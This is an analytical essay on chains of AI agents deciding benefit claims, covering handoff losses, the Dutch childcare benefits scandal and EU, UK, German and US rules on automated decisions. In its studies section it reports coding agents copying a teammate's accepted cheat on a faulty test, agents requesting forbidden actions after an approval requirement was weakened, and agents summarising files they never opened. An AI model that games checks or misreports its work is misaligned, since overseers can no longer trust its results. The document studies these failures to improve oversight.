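A handoff can also keep a fact but omit what it means for the next agent's decision. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented office tasks in which an action needed an approval that was missing. A reviewing agent identified the missing approval every time. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the requirement, and the last agent requested the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff left the approval for someone later in the chain to resolve, 76.7% weakened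 or lost the requirement, and the last agent requested the action in 60.8% of cases. The handoffs often still mentioned the missing approval, in one example as "a formality".

Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of bad handoffs by adding back the full requirement, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, an explicit stop label was enough by itself, but when the handoff mentioned the missing approval without the label, 73.4% of agents went ahead. The last agent had instructions to proceed despite mere caveats, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a sensibly designed chain. The handoffs weakened independently of that instruction. In the care worker's file, "Do not decide until the employer replies or the deadline passes" would be harder to ignore than "the employer has not replied about night staffing", which could easily become background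 information.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave a chain of five agents statements that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to write a "verified summary" for the next but had no way to verify anything. When one small model did all five steps, 62.7% of the statements still meant the same at the end, compared with 31.3% when five different small models did one step each. Both figures rose to about 96% or 97% when each statement was passed on with its source, its history and a label showing whether anything supported it. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the agents also had to return the statement in a separate field, which encourages copying.

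Splitting the facts between agents leads to worse decisions even when the agents can talk to each other. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic designed the task to mislead, so agents should do better on ordinary claims. But the evidence in the care worker's claim is divided in the same way, because the employer's version is on the form that everyone reads and her texts are mentioned only in the chat.

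Less evidence comes from real case files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a Canadian child welfare agency in which Llama 3.1 read about 6,000 case notes from 100 families and classified each note as relevant or not to the family's service plan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human readers was 0.60 in short cases, 0.40 in long ones and 0.47 in the longest. It missed a note about a psychiatric admission because it didn't connect the hospital's acronym, or the term "Form 1", with mental health.

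Moon and colleagues' model labelled the notes rather than summarising them, but a summariser has to make the same judgement about relevance. People also found this judgement hard. One plan called for a mediator between separated parents, and the caseworker had reluctantly filled that role herself. Agency staff could see arguments for and against counting her notes as relevant.

Agents also pick up habits from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems that contained a faulty test. No correct program could pass the test, and the instructions forbade workarounds. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59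 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

In casework, the equivalent shortcut might be closing a file without contacting the employer. If the checking agent approves the closure, other agents who can read the file may treat the shortcut as normal practice. Vaid tested only programming, so this is a guess. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, its cheating rate on a new problem was nearly back to normal (39% against 32%). Short notes therefore seem to spread fewer bad habits, but Liu found that they also lose facts. An agency can avoid both problems by giving every agent the claimant's and employer's documents and withholding other approved files until a person has checked them.

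### Who made the decision

Suppose the care worker asks who decided that she had left for personal reasons. The intake agent wrote "stress", the evidence agent combined that with the employer's phrase, and the eligibility agent applied the law to the facts it had. No official opened her file. The designer who limited the length of the intake summary, the manager who approved the checking agent, and the staff of the outside company that trained the model had never heard of her.

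When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to establish who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that individuals are responsible for their own contributions unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, because both approaches overlook what particular people did.

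Robodebt involved no AI agents, but responsibility for it was still spread among many people, including lawyers, ministers and compliance officers following a script. A chain of agents makes ignorance an easier excuse, because everyone involved can truthfully say they knew nothing about the claim. But ignorance excuses people only if it was reasonable. A designer who limited summaries to a few sentences and never tested what they left out should have known that some claimants would lose their best evidence.

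It may also be hard to tell afterwards which agent went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that different language models used to classify the failures gave conflicting results. The agency needs to keep, at least, a record of what each agent received and passed on.

### Remedies, from cheap to expensive

The easiest remedy is fewer handoffs. One agent could handle both intake and evidence, and could then go back to the care worker after reading the employer's form. Designers often split work among agents to keep each one's instructions simple, but Anthropic's and Liu's results suggest that a single agent with the whole file is a better starting point. The checking agent is worth keeping separate if it does catch different errors.

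Marking inferences as inferences costs little more than a change to the agents' instructions. The form of the mark matters. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) had two models compress notes about 60 claims to a few words each, with the doubt about each claim written either in a labelled field or as a remark in brackets. With the label, the doubt survived 30.3% of the time on one model and 56.1% on the other, against 14.4% and 40.8% for the remark in brackets. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. The space limits were extreme, but even labelled doubts often vanished, so a label is no substitute for the source. In the care worker's file, the entry could be:

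- Reason for leaving: DISPUTED.
- Claimant's account: unsafe night staffing, told manager three times (chat).
- Employer's account: "resigned, personal reasons" (form).
- Texts: requested, not received.
- Do not decide before the employer replies or the deadline passes.

The intake agent can also show the care worker its summary and ask what is missing, which takes her a minute or two. She is the person most likely to notice that the texts were left out. The agent has to tell her what the agency will use the summary for, which Robodebt recipients were never told.

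Passing the original documents along is more expensive because every agent has to read more text, and it exposes private information to more of the system. Liu's chains with access to the full record cost several times as much to run as the ordinary ones. For a claim with a few pages of evidence, that is probably still cheap compared with an appeal. Access alone isn't enough, though. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents often summarised files they had never opened. The checking agent should therefore read the care worker's own words and write down why she left before it sees the proposed decision.

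Naming one accountable official is the most demanding remedy if the agency takes it seriously. The official needs time to read samples of complete files, and the authority to change the agents' instructions, stop the chain and reopen the claims it has decided. If she lacks that authority, the agency has only chosen in advance whom to blame. On Thompson's account, appointing her doesn't excuse the designer or the manager. It gives the care worker someone who has to answer her question, although the official didn't decide the care worker's claim.

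## Recognising exceptions: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An official who reads the care worker's complete file may find that every fact is correct but the decision is still wrong. Suppose the agency's manual requires anyone who quits over safety to have complained first to the employer's "designated safety contact". The residential home has never appointed one, so nobody there could have complied with the rule. The eligibility agent reads the texts she sent to the manager, finds no complaint to a safety contact, and applies the rule accurately by proposing a refusal.

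Her case is an exception, a case in which the usual rule gives a result that the law or its purpose does not support. Designers can program the exceptions they think of, such as accepting a complaint to a manager where there is no safety contact. If they don't think of this one, her claim looks like any other that fails the rule. To spot the problem, the agent has to identify the rule's purpose, presumably to give the employer a chance to fix the danger, and recognise that the texts had already given the employer that chance.

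### Reconsidering a rule while deciding a case

*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) explains why software is bad at recognising exceptions. A street-level algorithm fills the gap between a general policy and a decision about a particular person, as Lipsky's frontline officials do. A caseworker who meets a new kind of case can refine her understanding of the rule before deciding the case. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, and that boundary changes only if somebody reports a mistake and developers then retrain the algorithm. The person whose case exposes the fault therefore gets the wrong decision, and any improvement helps only those who come later.

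One of their examples is Facebook's ban on nudity, which the company relaxed for pictures of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception required the baby to be feeding at that moment, and what to do if the child was much older. They argued about the reasons for the rule and settled on a boundary. The software that later detected nudity simply removed whatever resembled the pictures it had been trained to remove.

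Collecting more training data doesn't solve this, because an unusual combination of circumstances may be so rare that a hundred times as much data adds one example. Sending uncertain cases to a person only partly solves it, because an algorithm can assign high confidence to a case unlike any in its training data. Alkhatib and Bernstein also say their argument would be weaker if systems could adjust without feedback or retraining and stopped making confident mistakes about novel cases.

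### Whether this still holds for AI agents

Part of the argument no longer applies to language models. Without retraining, a model can write out a rule's purpose, compare it with the case and revise its conclusion before it answers. If someone gave a current model the care worker's file and asked whether any employee of the home could have complied, it would very likely identify the problem. It is less clear that the eligibility agent, instructed to apply the manual, would raise the question itself.

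The evidence on this is indirect. In Vaid's programming experiments, one model always reported the faulty test, which resembles a rule that no employee could satisfy. But unlike a failing program, a refused claim doesn't plainly show that something is wrong. Tu and colleagues found rigidity in commercial models, which is a worse sign, and the instruction that Afane and colleagues tried made models hold back on complete cases too. So current agents can reconsider a rule before deciding, but an agency can't count on them to do it unprompted, and prompting them produces false alarms.

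The claim about learning afterwards has held up better. A caseworker who works out that a text to the manager is good enough will remember it when the next worker from that home applies, and may tell her colleagues. An agent starts the next claim with the same model and manual as before. The agency can store earlier exceptions for its agents to consult, but a mistaken exception would then affect every similar claim, so a person should approve each entry.

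### A small fault and a whole year's benefit

The Dutch childcare allowance shows what happens when an agency can't or won't make exceptions. It began in 2005 and pays much of a family's childcare bill, with larger amounts for lower incomes, while parents pay the rest as a personal contribution. A benefits office within the tax administration paid the allowance in advance and checked the details later. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, some of these checks came as much as five years after the payment until 2011 because of an inadequate computer system.

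If the office found that a signature was missing or that the parent had not paid their full contribution, it set the allowance for the whole year to zero. The parent then had to repay all of it, although the money had already gone to the childcare provider. The courts also accepted that a contract without an hourly rate did not count as a contract, so the parent had no entitlement.

In 2019, the law professor Michiel Scheltema gave a simplified example. A parent receives €10,000 in allowance and should add €1,300 herself, but can prove only €1,000 of that payment. If the allowance were proportional to the share of the bill she could prove, she would keep €10,000 × 11,000 / 11,300, or about €9,735, and repay €265. The office demanded back the full €10,000, nearly 38 times as much.

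The allowance was largest for the poorest families, so they faced the largest repayment demands. A parent who struggled to repay could get a personal repayment plan unless the office believed she had acted with malice or gross negligence. In that case she had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if she failed, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Officials reported in 2019 that the office had refused about two thirds of requests for a plan on this ground, in many cases without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason was that the parent had been late to report that the childcare had stopped.

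### Why officials thought they had no choice

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, recommended a hardship clause, which would let the office depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. As the House of Representatives inquiry summarises it, the cabinet argued that an office with so many payments to make should "operate like a machine" and that exceptions would get in the way. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

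Even so, the law did not clearly require the office to take everything back. In 2009 the office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance to zero when a parent had paid no contribution. The lawyer thought that a lower allowance was possible and that the office needed to assess each case on its merits, but called the strict reading "arguable". The office chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters. It later applied the same approach to administrative mistakes.

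The office then defended its choice in court, and the highest court for such disputes, a separate division of the Council of State, accepted the strict reading. Officials came to treat this optional reading of the law as binding. In late 2012 the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, wanted to ask one group of parents only for their missing contributions. On 19 December the court upheld full recovery in a similar case, and his officials told him that he no longer had any other legal option. Two years later the tax administration itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contributions, but officials at the social affairs ministry opposed a change and neither minister pursued it.

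### How the court changed its mind

The dispute was largely about one section of the benefits law, under which a parent owed the full amount when the office revised an advance payment and demanded money back. For years the court interpreted this to mean that the office could not ask for less. In June 2016 the court stated explicitly that the office could not even take account of costs that a parent could prove they had paid.

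On 23 October 2019 the court interpreted the same words differently in the case of a family facing a demand for €34,566. It now held that the section established what the parent owed but did not oblige the office to collect all of it. The office therefore had to weigh the harm to the family and could reduce or drop its demand. The court also held that a parent who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to part of the allowance. The government introduced proportionate allowances two months later.

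People disagree about how much the judges knew. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the court's division, told a second inquiry that the tax authority had always said it would arrange affordable payments, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). The inquiry's report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), nevertheless concluded that the courts had known of the devastating results and ignored them. The court's own explanation in its 2019 judgment, that many cases over the years had shown how serious the financial consequences were, supports the inquiry's conclusion.

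The long agreement between office and court gives reason to doubt that an AI agent would have done better. The first inquiry asked a law professor, Sjoerd Zijlstra, to review the judgments and the legal literature. He found only two authors who had criticised the all-or-nothing line before the reversal, one in 2018 and one in 2019. An agent that had read every judgment and law journal up to 2017 would have found a settled rule that no legal author had challenged in print, and would probably have applied it. The signs that the rule was not working as it should were in the National Ombudsman's reports and in letters from parents.

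### Nationality and the risk model

From 2013 the office used a model to help choose whom to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how it worked. The model compared each application with the examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but could not see which indicators had produced a score.

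One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found records of its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. Being foreign raised an applicant's score, though it could not produce a high score alone. The authority called this unnecessary and discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depends partly on lawful residence, which the model did not consider. In a later letter to parliament, ministers acknowledged that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen number, had also brought nationality into the model. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful uses of nationality, including its use in the model.

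A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents. The benefits director said the purpose was to catch mistakes early and so spare parents a large repayment later.

### What the software did and what people did

Most of the financial ruin came from the all-or-nothing recovery rule and the way officials enforced it. Under that rule, even without the model, a parent picked at random who had a €300 gap in her records would still have owed the whole year's allowance. If the office had kept the model but recovered only the proportion in doubt, a foreign parent would still have faced more checks, which is unjust, but a small mistake would have cost her a few hundred euros. The model exposed foreign parents to the rule more often and gave staff no reason for its selections that they could question.

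Many parents came under suspicion without the model being involved. In 2013, after a gang had claimed Dutch benefits through false addresses, the tax administration set up a team to look for organised fraud. When it suspected a childcare provider, the office often stopped payments to all the provider's customers and then checked them with great distrust. Officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, but the inquiry found no figures to support that ratio. In the best-known investigation, payments were stopped even though the authorities had concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the provider. Officials also used data in this work. A government response published by Officiële bekendmakingen confirms that in two investigations they requested details of all applicants of a particular nationality.

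The office had a financial reason to continue. It received €25 million for extra checks and, until 2019, had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. The first inquiry did not examine the risk profiles, so we can't tell from its report how much they contributed to the scandal. The second inquiry did examine them, but still blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts for their own failures. It warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

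### Resignation and compensation

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. By then it had promised each affected family at least €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2021). About 69,500 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to an official progress report (Officiële bekendmakingen).

The finance ministry had paid just over €1.7 billion in this basic compensation by the end of 2025, according to its answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). By then it had finished almost all the assessments. Recognised parents received about €40,400 on average, and about 60% of them received exactly €30,000. Dividing the total by the average suggests that there were roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

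Parents who suffered larger losses can claim more, but the process is slow. Most choose to tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out the damages from it. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. The total may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published by a court in The Hague on 25 November 2026 that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

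The compensation scheme has also made errors. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports the newspaper NRC's finding that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, an estimate from seven people close to the assessments. The ministry will not reclaim the money, but internal warnings had gone unheeded and help for real victims was delayed as a result. If the estimate is right, the compensation scheme couldn't reliably identify the parents who were harmed when the benefits scheme treated honest people as cheats.

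### Four ways out of the chain

An agency needs several routes by which a claim can reach a person, because each misses cases that another can catch.

Fixed triggers are rules that send a claim to staff whenever a stated condition holds. Designers usually base them on the facts of a case, such as a missing document or an employer who disputes the claimant's account, but they can also base them on the result. The rule "Refer any demand that is more than five times the amount in doubt" would have sent the case of the parent Scheltema describes to staff, without the software needing to understand her situation. Triggers based on the result suit unforeseen cases because the designer only has to describe an unacceptable outcome, not everything that might cause it. The agency handling the care worker's claim could refer every refusal that rests on a single unmet formality.

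Checking for the agent's own uncertainty can catch subtler cases. Before the eligibility agent proposes a refusal, the agency could require it to write down what the rule is for, whether refusing this claimant serves that purpose, and whether she could have complied. The agency can also run the same file several times and refer it to a person if the results differ. Neither method catches confident, consistent mistakes like those that Simpson and colleagues found. Any agent in the chain should also be able to escalate a case directly to a person, because a doubt may be lost when it is summarised twice along the way.

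Random checks can find mistakes that produced no warning. Staff take a sample of the claims that the chain decided without them and decide each one from scratch. The agency can then estimate how many exceptions it is missing, but the checks help only the few people whose claims are in the sample.

Finally, the claimant can ask for an exception. She often knows the decisive fact, in this case that the home has no safety contact, and a button or phone line costs little. But she has to know that exceptions exist and be able to ask before the money stops. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite research that women ask for exceptions less often, so an agency that relied on requests alone could unintentionally treat men better. Dutch parents could object, but the office handled objections slowly and without independence from the official who had made the first decision. The second inquiry recommended a right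 to personal contact with the government.

### The arithmetic of referral

Suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 claims need an exception, and the router, the part of the system that decides which claims go to staff, finds 80% of them. Suppose it also wrongly refers 5% of the claims that don't need an exception.

| | Claims | Sent to staff | Left in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need an exception | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
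| Do not need one | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,500 | 93,500 |

Reviewing the 6,500 files at half an hour each takes 3,250 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and still leaves 400 people with the wrong result. Only one file in four needs an exception, so staff will mostly confirm what the chain proposed.

For *N* claims, if a share *p* need an exception, the router finds a share *s* of those and wrongly refers a share *f* of the others, the number of files is:

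*N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Because *p*, the share of claims that are exceptions, is small, the workload depends mostly on *f*, the share of other claims wrongly referred. Cutting *f* from 5% to 2% would reduce the files from 6,500 to 3,560. Making the router more cautious usually raises *f*. If it found 95% of exceptions but wrongly referred 15% of other claims, staff would receive 16,600 files. Finding the 300 extra people would take another 5,050 hours, or about 17 hours each, compared with two hours for each of the first 1,600. That time may still be worth spending when the alternative is a family losing its home.

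Random checks would find few of the remaining 400, who make up 0.43% of the claims left in the chain. A sample of 500 would contain about two on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. An agency that checked 500 files and found nothing wrong could easily conclude that it was missing nobody. Requests from claimants can help more. If half of the 400 asked for an exception and got one, 200 would remain, but those who don't ask may be the least able to cope with a refusal.

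### Medical and hardship exemptions in Medicaid

Medicaid's work requirement will test all of these routes on a large scale. A federal law of July 2025 requires most adults covered by Medicaid's expansion to low-income adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn an equivalent amount. States must start by 1 January 2027 and may start earlier, as Nebraska announced it would in May 2026. The federal government can extend a state's deadline to the end of 2028 at the latest.

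The law exempts people it calls "medically frail", including those with a disabling mental disorder, a substance use disorder or a serious or complex medical condition. It also exempts parents of children aged 13 or under and several other groups. States can also excuse people for a month of short-term hardship, such as a hospital stay, a long journey for treatment or a disaster in their county.

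Fixed triggers suit some of these exemptions because a hospital bill or a list of counties is enough to show that they apply. Medical frailty is harder to establish, since a new applicant may have no medical records with the programme, and someone with severe depression may not have seen a doctor. An intake agent could notice a remark about dialysis and ask a follow-up question. Hospital patients have to request the hardship exemption, and many will be too unwell to do so. The agency could offer it when the bill arrives.

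These exemptions will also be far more common than the exceptions in the table. If 30,000 of 100,000 people qualified, a router that found 80% of them would miss 6,000, and staff would receive 27,500 files. It would make more sense to let software grant the clear exemptions and have staff review the proposed refusals, much as Wisconsin did with its held-up unemployment claims.

Some hard cases will fit none of the exemptions. A volunteer might complete only 70 hours because the charity closed for a week after a burst pipe. The law has no general exemption for good cause, so an official who received her file might think it absurd for her to lose her health insurance but have no power to prevent it.

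### The power to depart from the rule

A perfect router would have done little for Dutch parents before October 2019. It would have sent their files to officials who believed they had to reclaim the full amount, and a court that agreed with the officials would have heard any appeal. An official who receives an escalated claim needs the legal power to decide it differently. A one-sentence hardship clause can provide that power, for example by letting her depart from a rule when applying it would harm the claimant out of proportion to the rule's purpose. The agency also has to give the power to her, rather than to a director who sees only a few files a year, and it shouldn't rate her lower for using it.

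Such a clause brings back the risk of bias that the Florida survey exposed. The official should therefore record which rule she departed from and why, so the agency can compare her exceptions with those of her colleagues.

Where officials think the law leaves them no room, the agency should get written legal advice on the point, including any more lenient reading that a court might accept. The State Advocate had offered such a reading in 2009. While the question is open, the official should at least be able to pause recovering money. In the summer of 2019, the Dutch junior finance minister knew that the parents in the best-known investigation had been wrongly suspected and that the office had used similar methods elsewhere. He let forced collection continue in the other cases until parliament made him stop it in November.

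In the care worker's case, the official needs the authority to accept two texts to a manager in place of a complaint to a safety contact who doesn't exist. The official should also be able to get the manual corrected, because the next person to resign from that home will have the same problem.

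## Deciding where a person must decide

Officials with the power to accept the care worker's texts can help her only if her claim is sent to one of them. The agency chooses many of the points at which a claim goes to a person. The law sets others, though legal systems differ on which decisions need a person and what that person must do.

### Discretion as the dividing line in Germany

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may let software issue a decision with no official involved only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

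German lawyers define discretion more narrowly than Kenneth Culp Davis did, as a choice between legal consequences, such as whether to reclaim an overpayment. A margin of assessment lets an official judge whether a case meets a vague condition without a court substituting its own view, but German courts rarely allow one. The question of whether someone had "good cause" therefore usually has one right answer in law, even if it is hard to find. So section 35a wouldn't necessarily stop software from deciding whether unsafe staffing was good cause.

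Most social benefits come under a looser rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which lets an agency fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. The care worker's dispute with her employer would surely be reason enough, but only if the dispute is still visible when the software checks whether the case needs an official.

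The federal government wants to change section 35a. Its modernisation agenda of October 2025, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, allows 12 months from the start of work to revise this and other laws so that agencies can make wide use of AI. A package of amendments to the Act in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses (4. Ausschuss)* (2026) covers matters such as email and electronic evidence but does not list section 35a, so the 2017 wording appears to still apply.

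Austria is stricter and requires a person to approve every official decision, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament. A government bill would change that by allowing fully automated written decisions, as the Parliament's notes to the bill (*Erläuterungen*) explain.

### When a score is already a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally may not rely on automation alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. For a benefits agency, the most important exception is a national law that authorises the automation and protects the people affected.

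A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it much less certain that an official's signature takes an agency's decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

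The eligibility agent's proposed refusal resembles SCHUFA's score. If officials sign nearly everything the agent proposes, a court could treat the proposal as the decision. The judgment concerned two separate companies, but it is reasonable to infer that it also applies to two steps inside one agency.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition with something weaker. By March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until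 they finish, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Meaningful involvement and human oversight

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in early 2026, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision, but it must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health records, and the intake agent's use of the word "stress" might bring the care worker's claim under it. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and a signature from someone who hasn't read the file is unlikely to count as meaningful.

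The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than individual decisions. Software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk. Article 14 requires such software to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, and disregarding its output or stopping it. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Article 14 does not require an official to decide each benefit claim.

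These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027.

### Merit staff in the United States

The American rules started as a protection against patronage. When Congress created the modern system of unemployment insurance in 1935, it left staffing to the states. Reports followed that payments were arriving weeks late and that some political appointees couldn't do the work. In 1939 Congress required the states to hire on merit. Ho and colleagues describe how federal agencies have since tried to apply that requirement to computers, with contradictory results.

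A Department of Labor letter of January 2021 reserves several tasks for merit staff, including advising a claimant on eligibility, analysing facts to make a determination, and making the determination itself. The letter also forbids automated findings of overpayment or fraud. On a plain reading, even a tool that analyses a case for an adjudicator could be doing work reserved for merit staff.

Yet in its 2012 handbook, the most recent edition when Ho and colleagues wrote, the department accepts that some states issue determinations with no adjudicator involved, often on questions such as whether a claimant was looking for work. Under the handbook, the facts "must lead to only one conclusion"; otherwise an adjudicator has to step in. Ho and colleagues think this condition would be very hard to enforce. Software also has to decide whether a claim meets the condition, and it may be working from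 a summary that leaves out the dispute.

A 1983 version of federal contracting policy classed programming and systems design as commercial work, which agencies should normally buy from contractors. A contractor may therefore decide how the software handles an empty field, although only a civil servant may decide how to handle the same gap in one claimant's form.

The other programmes have similar tensions. In food assistance, only merit staff may interview and certify applicants, but the federal regulator has encouraged states to experiment with bots. A 2013 federal rule called deciding Medicaid eligibility "an inherently governmental function", but most states now let software decide at least some applications. Ho and colleagues argue that such guidance leaves states choosing between breaking the staffing rules and missing the deadlines for paying people.

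| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Could the chain refuse the care worker with no official involved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, sections 35a and 31a | In force, with a revision of 35a planned | Probably not, because her employer disputes her account |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, while the EU negotiates amendments | Only if national law authorises it and protects her interests |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force | Generally yes, if she can comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene |
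| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for benefits software | Article 14 doesn't forbid it, but people must be able to oversee and stop the system |
| US merit staffing in unemployment insurance | Guidance still contradictory when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025 | No, under either the letter or the handbook |

### Whether the official changes anything

Requiring a person in a decision can have little effect, as Polish job centres show. From 2014 they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups based on a questionnaire, and the group determined what help each person could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. This seems to be partly because they were short of time and worried about justifying changes to a supervisor. The figure may slightly understate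 how often staff disagreed with the software, since those who typed in the answers could have steered the result beforehand, as caseworkers in Ontario did. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

When someone reports a child at risk in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener sees a score from 1 to 20 and decides whether to open an investigation. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

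In a later study of the same tool, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that following the scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, compared with 9% under the workers' actual decisions. The Associated Press, citing the same research, reported that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

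The Allegheny screeners could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's history, whereas a Polish clerk had mainly the questionnaire that produced the result. This probably explains part of the difference, though the two jobs differ in many other ways. An official who sees only the eligibility agent's summary of the care worker's claim is closer to the Polish clerk.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the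 third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

The experiments don't show that officials check advice well, since people may also trust a human expert too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when the researchers had made it wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. An agency therefore can't assume that experience alone will keep an adjudicator from following wrong advice.

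### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies expect people to spot bad advice from an algorithm and override it, which he argues people mostly can't do. He argues that the policies then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it. If the system does harm, the blame falls on a frontline worker instead of on whoever chose to buy it.

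Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Allegheny's screeners tended to resist bad scores, which makes the county a counterexample to Green's first argument. But the case also supports his demand for evidence, because nobody could have known how the screeners would respond without studying them. Another agency can't assume from one office's good result that its own reviewers will do as well.

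Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles, including treating someone with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. It also criticises lawmakers for requiring a person without saying which role that person should fill. An official who spends two minutes signing off a decision fills hardly any of these roles, but one who listens to the care worker may give her something worthwhile even if the error rate stays the same.

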